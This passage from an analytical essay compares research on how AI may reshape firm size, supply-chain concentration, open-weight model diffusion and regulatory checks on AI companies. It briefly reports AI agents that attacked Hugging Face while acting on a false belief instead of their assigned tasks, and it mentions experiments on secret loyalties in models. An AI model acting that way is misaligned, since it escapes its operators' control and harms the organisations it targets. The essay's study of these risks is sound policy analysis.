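On the available evidence, AI is well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ord in which the output of AI teams grew with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce about three to five times as much. Other studies found that systems of several agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, and that adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70% worse. Imas and colleagues add that Ord's figures probably understate the value of AI teams, because finishing a job sooner has value even when it takes more computing.

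The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated well with one another but badly with the company that ran them. Imas and colleagues treat the incident as an example of poor coordination because the agents acted on a false belief instead of doing their assigned tasks. The difference between these two kinds of coordination hardly matters for a firm's productivity, but it matters a great deal for the power to disrupt, because agents that don't do their assigned work can still carry out a successful attack.

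Imas and colleagues report that start-ups built around AI have so far employed 25% fewer people than similar firms of the same age, with smaller shares of managers and entry-level staff. This finding fits both their prediction and Klein and Wieczorek's, so it doesn't show which is right. Having fewer employees may not even make these organisations smaller. A company with 30 employees and 300 rented AI agents has a larger workforce than one with 40 employees and no agents, but statistics that count only people rank it lower. Imas and colleagues therefore want surveys to record what firms spend on AI as well as on staff.

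Better tests are possible, because each paper depends on a different cost.

| Paper | Central assumption | Expected result | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Wieczorek | The cost of checking work grows slowly as more providers take part | Many small specialists connected by a protocol | Adding a provider costs the same however many there are, and coordination cost per task stays steady |
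| Hadfield and Koh | AI lowers the cost of keeping different skills in one firm | A few firms that span many industries | Firms enter unrelated markets more cheaply than specialists can |
| Imas and colleagues | Better coordination lets a firm grow without losing productivity | Small firms below a threshold, and giant ones above it in large markets | Doubling the number of AI copies, with the same computing for each, more than doubles output |

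Klein and Wieczorek propose their own tests, and Imas and colleagues recommend measuring how output changes with the number of copies. Hadfield and Koh's argument only implies a test. The three predictions could each come true in different industries, or in the same industry at different times.

### The companies that sell the AI

All three papers are mainly about firms that use AI rather than firms that build it. Imas and colleagues assume that anyone can rent as many copies of an AI as they like at a fixed price, so the seller can't refuse a customer, run out of chips or raise the price. These are the assumptions that matter most for frontier AI companies. If the supply of AI is limited, a thousand small firms may all depend on the same few sellers, and those sellers may depend on their own suppliers.

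Akimitsu measures concentration at each stage of that supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, where 10,000 means a single supplier. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. The last column of the table below gives the number of equally sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

| Stage | Largest share | Index | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
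| Use of frontier models | 19%, one company | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74%, three companies | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100%, ASML | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 | 1.0 |

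High-bandwidth memory sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data, and advanced packaging joins the two. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints the finest circuits. Chipmakers also need small amounts of the metal gallium. Akimitsu gives no full index for the AI chips themselves, but one company supplies about 86% of them, which alone implies an index of at least 7,396.

The figures, from 2024 to 2026, show concentration increasing along the supply chain, not over time. They are least reliable for the companies that build the models. The figure for model use comes from one platform, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to different developers, so it misses everyone who goes directly to a developer. The market could be considerably more concentrated than 1,150 suggests. The index also treats each stage separately, which hides the influence of a company that both builds models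 and owns the data centres that run them.

The index is much higher when calculated by country than by organisation. For organisations that produce frontier models, it was about 490 in 2025. For their home countries, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, though the latest figure covers only 23 models and may change. China released 79 of the 164 models counted in 2025 and the United States 68. So although many companies compete to build models, the Chinese and US governments have legal authority over most of them.

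### What a chokepoint can do

The holder of a scarce input can do more harm by refusing to sell it than by raising its price. Akimitsu explains that a price rise affects a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, tripling its price would make the chip only 0.2% more expensive. Without gallium, the manufacturer couldn't make the chip at all. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

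Much of this power comes from processing plants rather than mineral deposits, so other countries can reduce it. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has 1.3% of the reserves, and it processes 93% of the world's graphite but has 32% of the reserves. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add the equipment to recover it without opening a new mine. However, Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived, and a new producer would have to expect to be undercut too. Rebuilding capacity would probably take years and public money.

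Electricity is scarce in another way, because many companies supply it but new capacity is slow to arrive. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. A typical new power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. A company that already has a connected site therefore has an advantage that a richer newcomer can't quickly buy.

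*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy* argues that AI rewards pooled capital, and these conditions support that argument. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which is a fourfold increase each year. A developer with a fixed budget can stay at the frontier only if the price of computing falls by three quarters every year. Genewein and colleagues describe a fall in the cost of a fixed task, but this doesn't keep such a developer at the frontier, because each year's leading models take more computing to train. Although a small group can do last year's work for much less, building this year's leading model still requires raising the money for chips, sites and power.

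### What open-weight models give a small group

Capability has nevertheless spread quickly. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Open-weight models are also popular. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

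Anthropic was able to detect and ban the spies who used Claude because they depended on the company for access. A small anonymous group that downloads a model avoids this dependence, since no company can withdraw a file from someone else's computer.

How much the delay matters depends on what the group wants to do. Breaking into a hospital that hasn't updated its software takes a fixed level of skill. If a closed model reaches that level in January and open-weight models lag by four to seven months, the group can get an open-weight model with the same skill between May and August. The delay helps the hospital only if it repairs its systems before then.

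The lag matters more when the group faces an opponent with the latest model. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every six months. A model four months behind could then handle tasks 63% as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind could handle tasks 45% as long. The group would be at a real disadvantage against a well-defended target but far from helpless, and an attacker can look for a target whose defenders use an older model.

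A group with a model file also needs computers to run it on. The group might run ten copies while a large company runs ten thousand. At the coordination rates Ord found, a thousand times as many copies working on one joint task would produce only about 28 to 110 times as much. Poor coordination among AI agents therefore protects small groups to some extent. The protection disappears if the company has a thousand separate tasks. If AI passes Imas and colleagues' threshold, the company would produce more than a thousand times as much as the group on a joint task.

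The group also has no control over whether the companies with the money and chips to train open-weight models keep releasing them. If they stopped, users could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind the frontier every month. Open-weight models are only a few months behind now partly because companies in China and elsewhere have made a business decision to release them, much as Xinbi's survival depended on Telegram's decision to leave it alone.

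Open-weight models give small groups more power to disrupt, but decisions about future models stay with whoever can pay to train them. Open-weight models also offer some protection against the coups that Forethought describes, because an executive can't take back abilities that the public already has. But even a lead of several months over open models could be decisive if AI research speeds up.

### Who can compel whom

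Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed unease that power is concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident". His description fits Farrell and Newman's account, in which hubs form without a plan, but it fits the supply chain less well, because China used export licences deliberately. Amodei's unease is also no check on Anthropic, because he can change his mind and his successor may not share it. A check requires someone else who can make the company act against its wishes.

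By this standard, the White House accord of September 2026 is weak, because it is voluntary. It may still have some effect, since a company that publicly breaks a promise risks embarrassment and gives its rivals an excuse to do the same. But embarrassment is least effective in the most important case, when a company believes it would lose the lead by keeping the promise. The accord also depends on the goodwill of the White House, which makes it a poor safeguard against a president who wants the companies' help.

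Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a model's provider, test the model and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. That is a substantial sum, but the company might be willing to pay it to stay ahead of its competitors.

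The Commission's power comes from the European market. An American company that wants European customers has to deal with the Commission, but it could withhold a model from Europe. The Commission probably has the least influence over models that companies keep for their own staff, which Forethought considers the most useful kind to a plotter.

Illinois has a law on audits. A company can abandon a voluntary audit when the results look inconvenient, but a legal duty remains until legislators or a court remove it. An audit still helps only if the auditor has enough access to find the problem, as the experiments on secret loyalties suggest, and if someone acts on the findings. A single state also has limited means against companies that operate worldwide, and Congress could override its rules.

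None of these three arrangements reaches far up the supply chain. Akimitsu points out that American regulators can block a merger between cloud companies, but they cannot order a foreign country to share its refineries, and they cannot create a second maker of lithography machines. For those parts of the chain, governments instead use export controls, which forbid companies under their authority to supply a particular customer or country.

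Export controls can deny a company the chips for its next model, whereas a fine only makes that model more expensive. A government can use them to stop a rival from building a model, but not to decide who is in charge inside its own leading company. They may even increase concentration at home, because a company whose foreign rivals can't buy chips faces less competition.
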